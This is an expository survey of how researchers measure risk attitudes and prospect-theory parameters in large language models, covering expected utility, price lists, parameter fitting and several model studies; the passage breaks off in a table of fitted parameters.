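# Risk attitudes and prospect-theory patterns in language models' choices between gambles

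## Theories of choice under risk and how risk attitudes are measured

Researchers can measure a large language model's attitude to risk by offering it choices such as one between a 50% chance of 20 dollars (otherwise nothing) and 8 dollars for sure. People who let models place bids, buy insurance or manage savings take on the model's attitude to risk, usually without having chosen it. A model that turns down favourable gambles earns its user less on average, while one that bets on long shots can lose more than the user can afford.

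A single choice between gambles is weak evidence of a model's attitude to risk, so researchers ask many such questions and compare the pattern of answers with theories that economists and psychologists developed to explain human choices. Under expected value theory, a gamble is worth its average payoff. Expected utility theory allows each extra dollar to add less value than the one before. Prospect theory accounts for several systematic ways in which people depart from both.

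### Expected value and expected utility

The expected value (EV) of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. For the opening gamble it is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 dollars. A chooser who maximises expected value therefore prefers the gamble to a sure 8 dollars and finds a sure 10 dollars exactly as good as the gamble. Economists call the sure amount that a chooser finds exactly as good as a gamble the certainty equivalent. A chooser is risk-averse if their certainty equivalent is below the expected value, risk-neutral if the two are equal, and risk-seeking if it is above. The risk premium is the certainty equivalent minus the expected value, divided by the absolute value of the expected value, so a negative premium means risk aversion.

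Expected utility theory, which von Neumann and Morgenstern put into its modern form in 1944, keeps the sum and changes what goes into it. Each payoff x first passes through a utility function u(x), which records how much the amount matters to the chooser:

EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + …

If u(x) = √x, the opening gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × √20, or about 2.24. A sure 5 dollars has the same utility, so the certainty equivalent is 5 dollars and the risk premium is −50%. A chooser with this utility function therefore takes the sure 8 dollars over the gamble. The square root is one case of u(x) = x^α, where the exponent α measures value curvature. A chooser with α = 1 is risk-neutral, and risk aversion grows stronger as α falls further below 1.

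Under expected utility theory, a curved utility function is not a mistake. Somebody with little money may have good reason to prefer a safe 8 dollars, and so may a model acting on that person's behalf. The theory does require consistent choices, and people often violate this requirement. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) asked 156 money managers to choose between prospects that depended on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. In the first problem, one option paid 25,000 dollars whatever happened. The other paid 25,000 dollars if the index rose by less than 30 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35 points, and 75,000 dollars if it rose by more than 35. Some 68% chose the certain 25,000. The second problem was the same except that both options paid nothing if the index rose by less than 30 points. Since that change affects both options equally, expected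 utility requires the same choice in both problems, yet 77% chose the option that could pay 75,000. No utility function can explain choosing the certain 25,000 in the first problem and the possible 75,000 in the second, as 53% of the managers did.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect theory*, had already traced part of this pattern to what they named the certainty effect: people give too little weight to outcomes that are merely probable compared with outcomes that are certain. Their alternative theory changes expected utility in two places. The chooser judges outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually the present situation, and a weighting function turns each probability into a decision weight. The 1992 paper gave both parts the formulas that nearly all later work uses. The value of an outcome is

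v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses.

Here λ is loss aversion. At λ = 1 a loss weighs as much as an equal gain, and at λ = 2 it weighs twice as much. The weight of a probability p is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

At γ = 1 the weight equals the probability. Below 1 the curve lifts small probabilities and presses down moderate and large ones.

Tversky and Kahneman fitted these formulas to the choices of 25 graduate students. The median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses, the median λ was 2.25, and the median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With these values, the 50% chance in the opening gamble has a weight of w(0.5) = 0.42, and the 20 dollars have a value of 20^0.88, or about 13.96. The product is 5.87, which is the value of a sure 5.87^(1/0.88), or about 7.5 dollars. The typical student of 1992 would therefore also have taken the sure 8, by a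 small margin. Most of the apparent risk aversion comes from the probability weight, because the exponent of 0.88 without any weighting gives a certainty equivalent of 9.10 dollars, close to the gamble's expected value of 10.

Prospect theory can predict both risk aversion and risk seeking in the same person because it transforms outcomes and probabilities separately. Under expected utility, a chooser with α below 1 values every gamble over gains below its expected value, whether the chance of winning is small or large. Prospect theory instead predicts a fourfold pattern, which the students' choices showed.

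| Gamble | Expected value | Certainty equivalent from the formulas | Median certainty equivalent of the 25 students | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning 100 dollars | 5 | 10 | 14 | risk-seeking |
| 95% chance of winning 100 dollars | 95 | 77 | 78 | risk-averse |
| 5% chance of losing 100 dollars | −5 | −8 | −8 | risk-averse |
| 95% chance of losing 100 dollars | −95 | −83 | −84 | risk-seeking |

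The full pattern appeared in 22 of the 25 students. The formulas reproduce it closely except for gambles with a small chance of a gain, which the students liked more than the fitted curve predicts.

Judging outcomes from a reference point also produces framing effects, in which the choice changes because the same outcomes are described as losses instead of gains. Suppose the chooser already holds the 20 dollars and faces a coin flip that may take it away. With the 1992 medians, this chooser would give up about 8.15 dollars to avoid the flip and keep 11.85. The same distribution of final money was worth only 7.5 dollars when described as a chance to win 20. If the alternative to the flip is a sure final amount of 10 dollars, the chooser therefore takes the sure amount in the gain version and gambles in the loss version. Expected value and expected utility, applied to the final amounts, predict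 the same choice in both versions.

Loss aversion affects choices only when a gamble mixes gains and losses. If every outcome is a loss, λ multiplies both sides of the comparison and drops out. For example, a coin flip might pay x dollars on heads and lose 100 dollars on tails. With λ = 2.25, an exponent of 0.88 and no probability weighting, the chooser accepts when x^0.88 > 2.25 × 100^0.88, or when x is above about 251 dollars. An expected-value maximiser accepts any prize over 100 dollars.

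The students' own median answer to this question was 202 dollars. The gap matters for reading later studies because it shows that λ depends on the formulas used to estimate it, so two studies can record identical choices and report different degrees of loss aversion. An answer of 202 dollars gives λ = 2.02 if value is linear, 1.86 if value has an exponent of 0.88, and about 1.72 if the 1992 probability weights are also added.

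### Price lists

Most experimenters prefer to infer a certainty equivalent from choices rather than ask for it directly. They usually use a price list, a series of choices that change step by step until the chooser switches from one option to the other. The best-known one comes from *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002). Each of its ten rows offers two gambles. Option A pays $2.00 or $1.60, and option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. The probability of the higher payoff is 10% in the first row and rises by 10 percentage points per row to 100% in the last, where the choice is between a certain $2.00 and a certain $3.85.

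An expected-value maximiser picks A four times and then moves to B, because A is worth 16 cents more on average in the fourth row and B is worth about 18 cents more in the fifth. A chooser with square-root utility picks A six times. Each switching point corresponds to a range of curvature, so picking A four times is consistent with a utility exponent between 0.85 and 1.15, and picking it six times with one between 0.32 and 0.59.

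Converting a switching point into a measure of curvature assumes that the chooser does not distort probabilities. A chooser with the median prospect-theory parameters from 1992 has only mild curvature (an exponent of 0.88) but also picks A six times, because underweighting middling probabilities makes B look worse than it is. The list alone cannot distinguish this person from the one with square-root utility, although they value the opening gamble at 7.5 and 5 dollars respectively. Separating curvature from weighting requires several lists with different probabilities, and measuring λ requires at least one list with losses. For a study in Vietnam published in 2010, Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen designed three lists that do both, and two of the language-model studies discussed in later sections use them.

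The second common format compares one gamble with a list of sure amounts. Tversky and Kahneman used seven amounts spaced between the gamble's best and worst outcomes, then a second, finer set around the switching point. They took the midpoint between the lowest amount accepted and the highest rejected in the second set as the certainty equivalent. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Yang and Tam, 2025) puts nearly the same task into a prompt. In its example, a gamble pays 200 dollars with a probability of 30% and 100 dollars with a probability of 70%. The prompt gives the expected value, 130 dollars, as Tversky and Kahneman's computer display did for their student subjects. It then asks the model to accept or reject each of seven sure sums: 200, 178.18, 158.74, 141.42, 125.99, 112.25 and 100 dollars. The certainty equivalent lies where the model switches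 from accepting to rejecting.

An expected-value maximiser values this gamble at 130 dollars, a chooser with square-root utility at 126.40, and a chooser with the 1992 median parameters at 131. All three accept 141.42 and reject 125.99, so they give the same answers and this list cannot distinguish them. Telling the theories apart requires a set of gambles that includes long shots and near-certainties.

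A price list works only if the chooser switches once. In Holt and Laury's first round, 28 of 212 people switched back from B to A, so the experimenters counted safe choices instead of looking for a single switch point. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) instead fitted prospect theory only to models that passed a test of orderly switching. Excluding models that switch erratically tends to leave a study describing the more capable ones.

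### From choices to parameters

The parameters α, λ and γ can be estimated from the switching points in two ways. *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses the stricter one. If a model picks A in one row and B in the next, A must have had the higher value in the first of those rows and B in the second. Each switch gives a pair of inequalities, and the estimate is the midpoint of the range of parameters that satisfies all of them. This method assumes that the model never makes a mistake when choosing.

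Language models do give mixed answers. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model samples its next word, and unless it stands at or near zero the same question, put a hundred times, may bring back "gamble" sixty times and "sure amount" forty. The other method uses those proportions. It assumes a logit rule, which turns the difference between two values V into a probability of choice:

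P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(V(gamble) − V(sure amount))))

When the two values are equal, the probability of choosing either option is one half. As the gap grows, the higher-valued option is chosen more often, and the sensitivity s sets how quickly this happens. A computer then searches for the parameters that make the observed proportions most likely. For the opening choice with s = 1, an expected-value maximiser compares 10 with 8 and gambles 88% of the time. The chooser with the 1992 medians compares 5.87 with 8^0.88 = 6.23 and gambles 41% of the time.

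The rule's predictions depend on the absolute size of the value difference. If every amount is multiplied by ten, so that the choice is between a 50% chance of 200 dollars and a sure 80 dollars, the 1992 medians still rank the options in the same order, but the predicted rate of gambling drops from 41% to 6%. Researchers can account for this by estimating s along with the other parameters. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) fixes s at 1, so the remaining parameters have to account for randomness as well. A low exponent shrinks the differences between values, so a model that answers erratically can be fitted with a low exponent and appear risk-averse. Holt and Laury used a rule in which the probability depends on the ratio of the two utilities. Under a power function, that ratio does not change when all payoffs grow by the same factor.

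Studies also differ in how they combine two gains in one gamble. In the 1992 theory, the chooser treats the smaller gain as certain and weights only the difference between the two, so the gamble's value is V = v(y) + w(p)(v(x) − v(y)), where x is the larger gain and p its probability. Wang and colleagues and Jia and colleagues do the same. Liu and colleagues use the plain sum w(p₁)v(x₁) + w(p₂)v(x₂), in which the two weights need not add up to 1. With the 1992 median parameters, the certainty equivalent in Liu and colleagues' example is 131 dollars by the first formula and 114 by the second, which moves the switching point by one row. Parameters from the two formulas are therefore not directly comparable.

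Both estimation methods produce parameter values for almost any set of choices, including choices that prospect theory describes badly. An estimate of λ is meaningful only if the fitted formulas also predict the model's answers well, which several studies do not test.

### Human benchmarks and their weak points

Papers on language models usually compare their estimates with the 1992 medians, which come from 25 students at Berkeley and Stanford who were paid 25 dollars regardless of their choices. Estimates of loss aversion now have a much broader base. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, collected 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles that appeared between 1992 and 2017. They estimated a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. The earlier working paper, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021),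 *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, reports that the raw estimates have a median of 1.69 and that about 94% of them exceed 1. It also cites a smaller analysis by Walasek and colleagues, who refitted a single model to the original data of 17 articles and found an average of only 1.31. A language model with λ = 1.5 is therefore well within the range of published human results, even though it looks unusually indifferent to losses when compared with the 1992 median of 2.25.

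Paying people real money also affects their choices when the stakes are high. In Holt and Laury's experiment, about two thirds of the participants were risk-averse at stakes of a few dollars, and the average number of safe choices was 5.2, compared with four for a risk-neutral person. When the experimenters multiplied the payoffs by 20, 50 and 90 and paid them in cash, the average rose to 6.0, 6.8 and 7.2. When the same large payoffs were hypothetical, it was 4.9, 5.1 and 5.3. Tversky and Kahneman had defended paying a flat fee by arguing that payment by results made little difference in choices of this type. The low-stakes rounds support this, but people evidently do not foresee how cautious they become when several hundred dollars are at stake. A language model receives no money, so its choices resemble those in the hypothetical condition. The fair comparison is with people who also made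 hypothetical choices, though even that comparison tells us little about what the same people would do with real money.

The hardest problem for any benchmark is that people's measured risk attitudes change from test to test. Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017), in *The risk elicitation puzzle*, gave 1,507 people six standard tasks with real payoffs and classed each person as risk-seeking or risk-averse in each task. The share of risk-seekers ranged from zero in a task with an inflating balloon to 79% in a card game. Only 13% of participants fell into the same class in every task, about what the overall frequencies would produce by chance. People's risk attitudes relative to one another were not stable either, with correlations between tasks of only 0.06 to 0.34. Estimates of prospect-theory parameters also varied. The median loss-aversion parameter λ was 1.64 in a set of price lists, 1.36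 in a series of lotteries that adapted to earlier answers, and 0.43 in the card game, where the typical player weighed gains more heavily than losses.

Stability means giving the same answer when a question is repeated or reworded without changing the decision, while consistency means showing the same attitude across different kinds of decision. People are moderately stable at best. When the students in the 1992 study faced six of the gambles again in a later session, the correlation between their two answers averaged 0.55. Pedroni and colleagues' evidence suggests that people are hardly consistent at all. A language model that is cautious on one list and bold on another would therefore depart from expected utility theory, but this alone would not distinguish it from people.

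### A note on symbols

Papers use the same letters for different things. Wang and colleagues write the value of a gain x as x^σ, so a higher σ means less risk aversion, while Jia and colleagues write it as x^(1−σ), so a higher σ means more. A reported σ of 0.4 is therefore an exponent of 0.4 in the first paper and 0.6 in the second. Most authors use α for the exponent on gains, but Jia and colleagues use it for probability weighting.

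| Work | Exponent on gains | Probability weighting | Loss aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | α | γ for gains, δ for losses | λ |
| Holt and Laury | 1 − r | none | none |
| Ross and colleagues | α | φ | λ |
| Liu and colleagues | α | φ | λ |
| Jia and colleagues | 1 − σ | α, in a different formula | λ |
| Wang and colleagues | σ | γ | λ |

From here on, α stands for the exponent on the payoff, λ for loss aversion and γ for probability weighting, whatever letters the original paper used. Payoff exponents convert exactly, but the weighting parameter of Jia and colleagues does not, because it belongs to a different formula, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ). Like Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 curve, this formula leaves probabilities undistorted when γ is 1 and inflates small ones when γ is below 1. However, the same γ can distort probabilities by different amounts in the two formulas. When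 γ is 0.61, a 50% chance gets a weight of 0.45 in the formula Jia and colleagues use and 0.42 in Tversky and Kahneman's.

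## Classic choice questions put to language models

The simplest way to look for prospect-theory behaviour in a language model is to give it the problems that Kahneman and Tversky gave to people and compare the answers. In the first of a pair of problems from 1979, the chooser has just received 1,000 dollars and picks between a 50% chance of winning another 1,000 and a sure 500. In the second, the chooser has received 2,000 dollars and picks between a 50% chance of losing 1,000 and a sure loss of 500. Both problems offer a choice between ending up with 1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending up with 1,000 or 2,000. Most people took the sure amount in the first problem and gambled in the second.

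Researchers who use this design label a model's pair of answers human-like if it matches that majority pattern and rational if the model takes the sure amount both times. Any other combination counts as neither. The label "rational" assumes a risk-averse chooser, though someone who gambles both times is just as consistent. An expected-value maximiser is indifferent in both problems, because each gamble's expected value equals the sure amount, and could give any of the four pairs of answers.

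### GPT-3 in 2022

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, tested the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to continue text. Their results are now mostly of historical interest. They repeated Kahneman and Tversky's comparisons of paired problems, using the probability that GPT-3 assigned to each option in place of the share of people who chose it, and found three of the six effects they tested for. GPT-3 showed a framing effect and a certainty effect, preferring guaranteed outcomes to risky ones with slightly higher expected values. It also gave more weight to an increase from a 1% to a 2% chance than to one from 41% to 42%, as prospect theory predicts. On Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 curve, the first increase adds about 2.6 percentage points of decision weight and the second about 0.5.

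Binz and Schulz also gave GPT-3 more than 13,000 gambles from a benchmark collection and measured how much expected value it lost by choosing the worse option. Only the largest of the four GPT-3 versions did better than chance, and it did worse than people. This weakens the case that the three effects reflect preferences, because a model that often fails to identify the better gamble may show a pattern in its errors without having a settled attitude to risk.

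### Twelve models from 2022 to 2024

The most detailed application of the design is Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), *Behavioral Economics of AI*. They put sixteen questions from the psychology literature to twelve models, three each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and collected 100 answers per question at a temperature of 0.5. Ten questions concerned beliefs and had answers that the model could work out. Six concerned preferences, and three of those came from prospect theory:

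- Diminishing sensitivity: the pair of problems described above.
- Loss aversion: accept or turn down a coin flip that wins 110 dollars or loses 100.
- Probability weighting: a 0.1% chance of winning 5,000 dollars or a sure 5 dollars, then a 0.1% chance of losing 5,000 or a sure loss of 5.

The other three preference questions were about whether to drive five minutes to save 5 dollars on a calculator that was either cheap or expensive (narrow framing), whether to bet on an urn with a known or an unknown mix of balls (ambiguity aversion), and whether to wait a day for an extra 10 dollars, with the wait starting either now or a month from now (hyperbolic discounting). For each company's largest recent model, the table gives the percentage of human-like answers, then the percentage of rational answers. The remaining answers were neither.

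| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing sensitivity | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Loss aversion | 0 / 100 | 66 / 34 | 88 / 12 | 0 / 100 |
| Probability weighting | 0 / 92 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 28 |
| Narrow framing | 81 / 19 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Ambiguity aversion | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Hyperbolic discounting | 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 93 / 7 |

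Bini and colleagues summarise these results by counting the questions on which most of a model's answers were human-like: five of six for Gemini 1.5 Pro, four for Claude 3 Opus, and three each for GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B. The count is misleading as evidence about prospect theory, because Llama 3 70B gave no human-like answers to the three prospect-theory questions. Its score comes entirely from the questions about the calculator, the urn and the waiting time.

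None of these four models gave human-like answers to the probability-weighting question. The human-like pair of answers, which follows the fourfold pattern, is to take the long shot on the gain and then the sure loss of 5 dollars. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro also never chose the sure amount both times, so they must either have gambled both times or have taken the sure gain and then gambled on the loss. The second possibility would mean that they were cautious with gains and bold with losses, the opposite of what people do in this case, but the three scoring categories do not distinguish between the two possibilities.

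In two of the three prospect-theory questions, the gamble and the sure amount have the same expected value, so neither is better by that measure. Only the coin flip has a better option, since accepting it gains 5 dollars on average. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B always accepted, so their answers to all three questions are consistent with maximising expected value and having some habit for breaking ties. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro turned down the favourable bet most of the time. This departs from expected utility only if the chooser is not very poor, since a person with a square-root utility function over total wealth and less than about 550 dollars should also refuse.

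Most of the shares in the table are 0 or 100. Bini and colleagues treat each of the 100 answers as if it came from a separate participant and test whether the share exceeds one half. A very small p-value here means that the model would give the same answer again to the same wording, but it is not evidence of how the model would answer a different question on the same theme.

#### Larger and newer models

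Bini and colleagues compared each company's large recent model with its predecessor and with a smaller model of the same generation. On belief questions, the newer models were 41 percentage points more likely than their predecessors to answer rationally and 33 points less likely to make the typical human error. On preference questions, they were 23 points less likely to answer rationally and 27 points more likely to give the human-like answer. Size had a similar effect. The large models gave 24 points more rational answers than the small ones on beliefs and 33 points fewer on preferences. They also gave 22 points more human-like answers on preferences, but this difference was not statistically significant.

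The improvement is clear on one of the belief questions, which asks whether a town's large or small hospital records more days on which over 60% of the babies are boys. The right answer is the small one, because small samples vary more. In 2022, GPT-3 had answered that the two were about equal, the same mistake that people make. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly all 100 times. Preference questions have no correct answer to calculate, so better arithmetic alone does not settle them. Bini and colleagues conjecture that the human-like preferences come from post-training, the stage in which developers adjust a model to behave as they want, and particularly from rewarding it for answers that human raters prefer, but they did not test this.

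The trend is tentative because it rests on six preference questions, only three of them about prospect theory. The comparison by size also treats GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, although OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size and the model scores higher than GPT-4 on the general knowledge benchmark that Bini and colleagues list.

The biggest reason is the models' age. Developers released all twelve between 2022 and 2024, and none is a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. The prompt also asked for the choice before the explanation, so the models had little room to calculate before choosing. A revised draft, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), *Behavioral Economics of AI*, adds a task in which models look at a stock's price chart and decide how much to invest. Here too, the larger models resembled human investors more closely than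 the smaller ones, in that visually striking parts of the chart influenced them more. But the draft uses the same twelve models, and evidence from later generations, discussed with described decisions below, suggests the opposite.

### New scenarios with the same numbers

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, wrote new scenarios instead of using the famous problems. He tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with and without its step-by-step mode. Each scenario offered a sure half point, a 50% chance of one point, or a 25% chance of two points, so all three options had an expected value of 0.5. Each scenario had a gain version and a loss version, and every model answered each version 25 times. Payne scored the options 0, 1 and 2 from safest to riskiest and subtracted the average score in the gain version from the average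 in the loss version. A positive difference, which can be at most 2, means the model took more risk in the loss version, as prospect theory predicts.

| Scenario | Sure option chosen, gain version | Sure option chosen, loss version | Difference in risk score, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 89% | 8% | +1.40 to +1.84 |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% | +0.24 to +0.64 |
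| Maritime crisis | 55% | 24% | +0.23 to +0.44 |
| Border dispute, in French | 40% | 25% | −0.16 to +0.45 |
| Trade route | 82% | 88% | −0.36 to +0.08 |
| Business merger | 62% | 66% | −0.24 to +0.12 |
| Career change | 42% | 87% | −0.60 to −0.37 |

Results did not differ systematically between the reasoning models and the others, but they differed a great deal between scenarios. Since the numbers were the same in every scenario, Payne concludes that the bias comes from the language, because the models learned human habits of judgment from human text and different vocabularies trigger different habits.

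The table shows that the story around a gamble can affect choices more than the gamble itself. It is less clear whether the table shows a framing effect, because several of Payne's pairs describe different situations. In the championship game, the score is tied in the gain version, but the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left in the loss version. No option closes a 15-point gap, so a coach who cares about winning has nothing to lose by gambling, and GPT-4o gave roughly this reason for doing so. The career scenario instead favors the safe option, because a person in a collapsing industry has good reason to take a guaranteed job, as the models mostly did.

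The border and maritime scenarios are better tests. In both versions of each, a rival state has occupied disputed territory, and the main difference is whether the text stresses the threat or the opportunity. All ten differences (five models, two scenarios) were positive, and seven were statistically significant. This is reasonable evidence that gain and loss wording affected these models' choices. The effect was moderate and consisted almost entirely of a shift from negotiating to a proportional military response. The models chose the riskiest option, a full military operation, once across the three English-language scenarios about conflict between states. Their written reasons mentioned casualties, allies and the danger of a wider war, which the points did not capture, so a refusal to escalate is weak evidence of aversion to variance.

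Payne translated the border dispute into French and kept the situation the same, which makes this the cleanest comparison for isolating the effect of language. In the gain version, the models chose the sure option 40% of the time in French and 68% in English. In the loss version, the rate was nearly the same in both languages. The comparison covers only one scenario, however.

#### The mathematical version

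Payne's strongest claim is that the models reason perfectly in symbols and pick up the bias when the problem is in words. This is based on another condition, in which GPT-4o and o3 received the same three options in mathematical notation with no story. When allowed to call the options equally good, o3 did so in all 200 answers and GPT-4o in 196 of 200, whether the problem started from a loss or a gain.

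The prompt undermines this conclusion. It defined the value of a change Δ as V(Δ) = Δ and asked for the action with the highest expected V. This is a definition of risk neutrality, so the models only had to follow the instruction and do the arithmetic. A model with a strong aversion to losses would also have reported indifference if it could do the arithmetic. The gain and loss versions differed only in the starting point, which the prompt subtracted before any value was calculated, so there was no framing left to respond to. The condition therefore removed both the story and the freedom to have a risk attitude, and either change could explain why the effect disappeared. A fair control would have listed the bare amounts and probabilities, once as gains and once as losses, and asked which option the model preferred.

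When Payne required the models to pick one option, both took the sure half point in every usable answer. He interprets this as an aversion to variance that the models already had. In one answer, o3 did call the risk-free option a natural tie-breaker. But the sure option was also listed first in the prompt, so a habit of picking the first of several equal options would have produced the same result.

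### Recall, and how little one question measures

In all these experiments, the model may have seen the question before. Binz and Schulz raised this objection after giving GPT-3 twelve well-known reasoning puzzles, all of which it answered either correctly or with a typical human mistake. They then made small changes to the puzzles. One puzzle shows four cards marked A, K, 4 and 7 and asks which to turn over to test a rule. GPT-3 gave the right answer, A and 7, which most people miss. When the same cards appeared in the order 4, 7, A, K, it chose A and K. The order does not affect the correct answer, so this suggests that GPT-3 did not understand the rule.

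Textbooks print Kahneman and Tversky's problems with the majority answers and an explanation of why those answers are inconsistent, so a model could produce either the human-like answer or the rational one from memory. Bini and colleagues kept the original amounts in their prospect-theory questions. The only change they report is to the calculator problem, where they shortened a 20-minute drive to 5 minutes to allow for inflation.

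Recall of the published human answers does not explain everything, because otherwise GPT-3 should have shown all six effects and the four large models should have given some human-like answers on probability weighting. But one of Bini and colleagues' experiments suggests that text about prospect theory can influence the answers. They put a summary of the 1979 paper in the prompt and told the models to avoid the mistakes it described. Rational answers to the three prospect-theory questions fell by 26 percentage points, and human-like answers rose by about 18, though the rise was only marginally significant. Bini and colleagues suspect information overload. Describing how people choose may also make those choices more likely in the output, regardless of the instruction that comes with the description. Similar text in the training data could have the same effect.

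New material only partly addresses the concern that models recall the classic questions. The 13,000 gambles in Binz and Schulz's test are too many and too obscure for a model to have learned each from a textbook, but they used them to measure the quality of GPT-3's choices, while the evidence for the three effects came from comparing paired problems. Payne argues that his results cannot come from a memorised rule such as "gamble when losing", because that rule would have applied to the career scenario as well. This is a good argument against the simplest form of recall, but the models may still be repeating how people usually write about coaches and diplomats, which Payne accepts and regards as the mechanism. A model may also recognise the experiment despite new wording. In one answer to the mathematical version, o3 described the value function as the one from prospect theory.

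Even a completely new question would measure very little by itself. If value is linear and the chooser does not distort probabilities, refusing a coin flip that wins 110 dollars or loses 100 means only that λ is above 1.1, so a chooser with λ = 1.2 refuses just as one with λ = 4 does. The choice between a sure loss of 500 dollars and a 50% chance of losing 1,000 is no more precise. Tversky and Kahneman's median chooser from 1992 would pay up to about 408 dollars to avoid the gamble, while an expected-value maximiser would pay up to 500. When the sure loss is 500, the median chooser gambles and the expected-value maximiser is indifferent, so a model that gambles could be either. A sure loss between 408 and 500, such as 450, would separate them, and a price list would narrow the estimate further.

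## Price lists and fitted prospect-theory parameters

Four studies have used price lists or similar sets of gambles to estimate prospect-theory parameters for language models released between 2023 and 2026. Their estimates of loss aversion range from 0.01 to 6.3, and much of that spread comes from differences in how they estimated the parameters from the models' choices.

### From switching rows to parameters

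Jia and colleagues used the three lists that Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen designed for Vietnam, with these payoffs in dollars:

| List | Option A | Option B | Change from row to row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% chance of 20, otherwise 5 | 10% chance of a prize, otherwise 2 | The prize rises from 34 to 850 over 14 rows |
| 2 | 90% chance of 20, otherwise 15 | 70% chance of a prize, otherwise 2 | The prize rises from 27 to 65 over 14 rows |
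| 3 | Coin flip with a small loss | Coin flip with a larger loss and a larger win | B improves relative to A over 7 rows |

The model names the last row in which it still prefers A. An expected-value maximiser would name row 7 in the first list, where B's prize is $75 and its expected value is $9.30, against $9.50 for A. In row 8, B's prize rises to $92 and its expected value to $11. In the second list, the options have equal expected value in row 1 and B's is higher from row 2 on, so the maximiser would name row 1. It would also name row 1 in the third list.

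Suppose that a model instead names row 6 in each of the first two lists. In list 1 the prize is 62 dollars in row 6 and 75 in row 7, so α and γ must satisfy

5^α + w(0.3)(20^α − 5^α) > 2^α + w(0.1)(62^α − 2^α)

and the opposite inequality with 75 in place of 62. Many pairs of values do. List 2 supplies two more inequalities that rule most of them out, as the answers of four imaginary choosers show (with Jia and colleagues' weighting formula):

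| α | γ | Last A row, list 1 | Last A row, list 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 6 | 6 |

The last two choosers give the same answer in list 1, and the second and fourth give the same answer in list 2. An answer of row 6 in both lists is consistent only with α between about 0.69 and 0.81 and γ between about 0.65 and 0.76. The estimates are the midpoints of these ranges, roughly 0.75 and 0.7.

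The estimate of loss aversion, λ, comes from list 3, where every outcome has a 50% chance and the probability weights cancel. The chooser prefers A as long as λ is larger than B's extra winnings divided by its extra losses, both measured in value. With α = 0.75, that ratio is 0.30 in row 1 and then 1.51, 1.78, 2.29, 3.64, 4.76 and 13.6. A model that names row 3 as the last row where it prefers A has a λ between 1.78 and 2.29, and the estimate is the midpoint, 2.03. A model that names row 6, the last answer the prompt allows, has a λ between 4.76 and 13.6, and the estimate is 9.2.

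### Three explanations for one certainty equivalent

Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen needed two lists for gains because a single gamble cannot separate curvature from probability weighting. For example, a model might choose a coin flip for 20 dollars until the sure alternative exceeds 7 dollars. If it does not distort probabilities and its value function is x^α, then 0.5 × 20^α must equal 7^α, which gives α = 0.66. If value is linear instead, the weight of a 50% chance must be 7/20, or 0.35. Tversky and Kahneman's formula gives that weight at both γ = 0.495 and γ = 2.02, because γ and 1/γ always give a 50% chance the same weight. The formula overweights small probabilities at the lower value, as people do, and underweights them at the higher one.

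All three choosers look identical on the coin flip, and they part when the chance of winning the 20 dollars changes. The last three columns give their certainty equivalents in dollars:

| Chance of winning 20 dollars | Expected value | α = 0.66, γ = 1 | α = 1, γ = 0.495 | α = 1, γ = 2.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 0.61 | 3.95 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 10 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| 90% | 18 | 17.05 | 11.74 | 17.86 |

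The human-like weighting curve is easy to distinguish at both ends, but the first and third choosers stay within a dollar of each other throughout, so telling them apart requires a price list with small steps or very consistent answers. The third explanation is seldom needed for people's choices, but it is needed for language models because some of their fitted values of γ are well above 1.

### Estimates for models of 2023 and 2024

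Jia and colleagues gave the price lists to GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro 300 times each, without describing a person in the prompt. The table shows the average fitted parameters, with the exponent converted to α, and the certainty equivalent they imply for a 50% chance of $20.

| Chooser | α | γ | λ | Implied certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.40 | 1.18 | 1.48 | 3.90 |
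| Claude 3 Opus | 0.69 | 0.76 | 6.32 | 6.70 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.50 | 0.88 | 2.33 | 4.70 |
| Human sample used for comparison | 0.52 | 0.69 | 3.47 | 4.50 |

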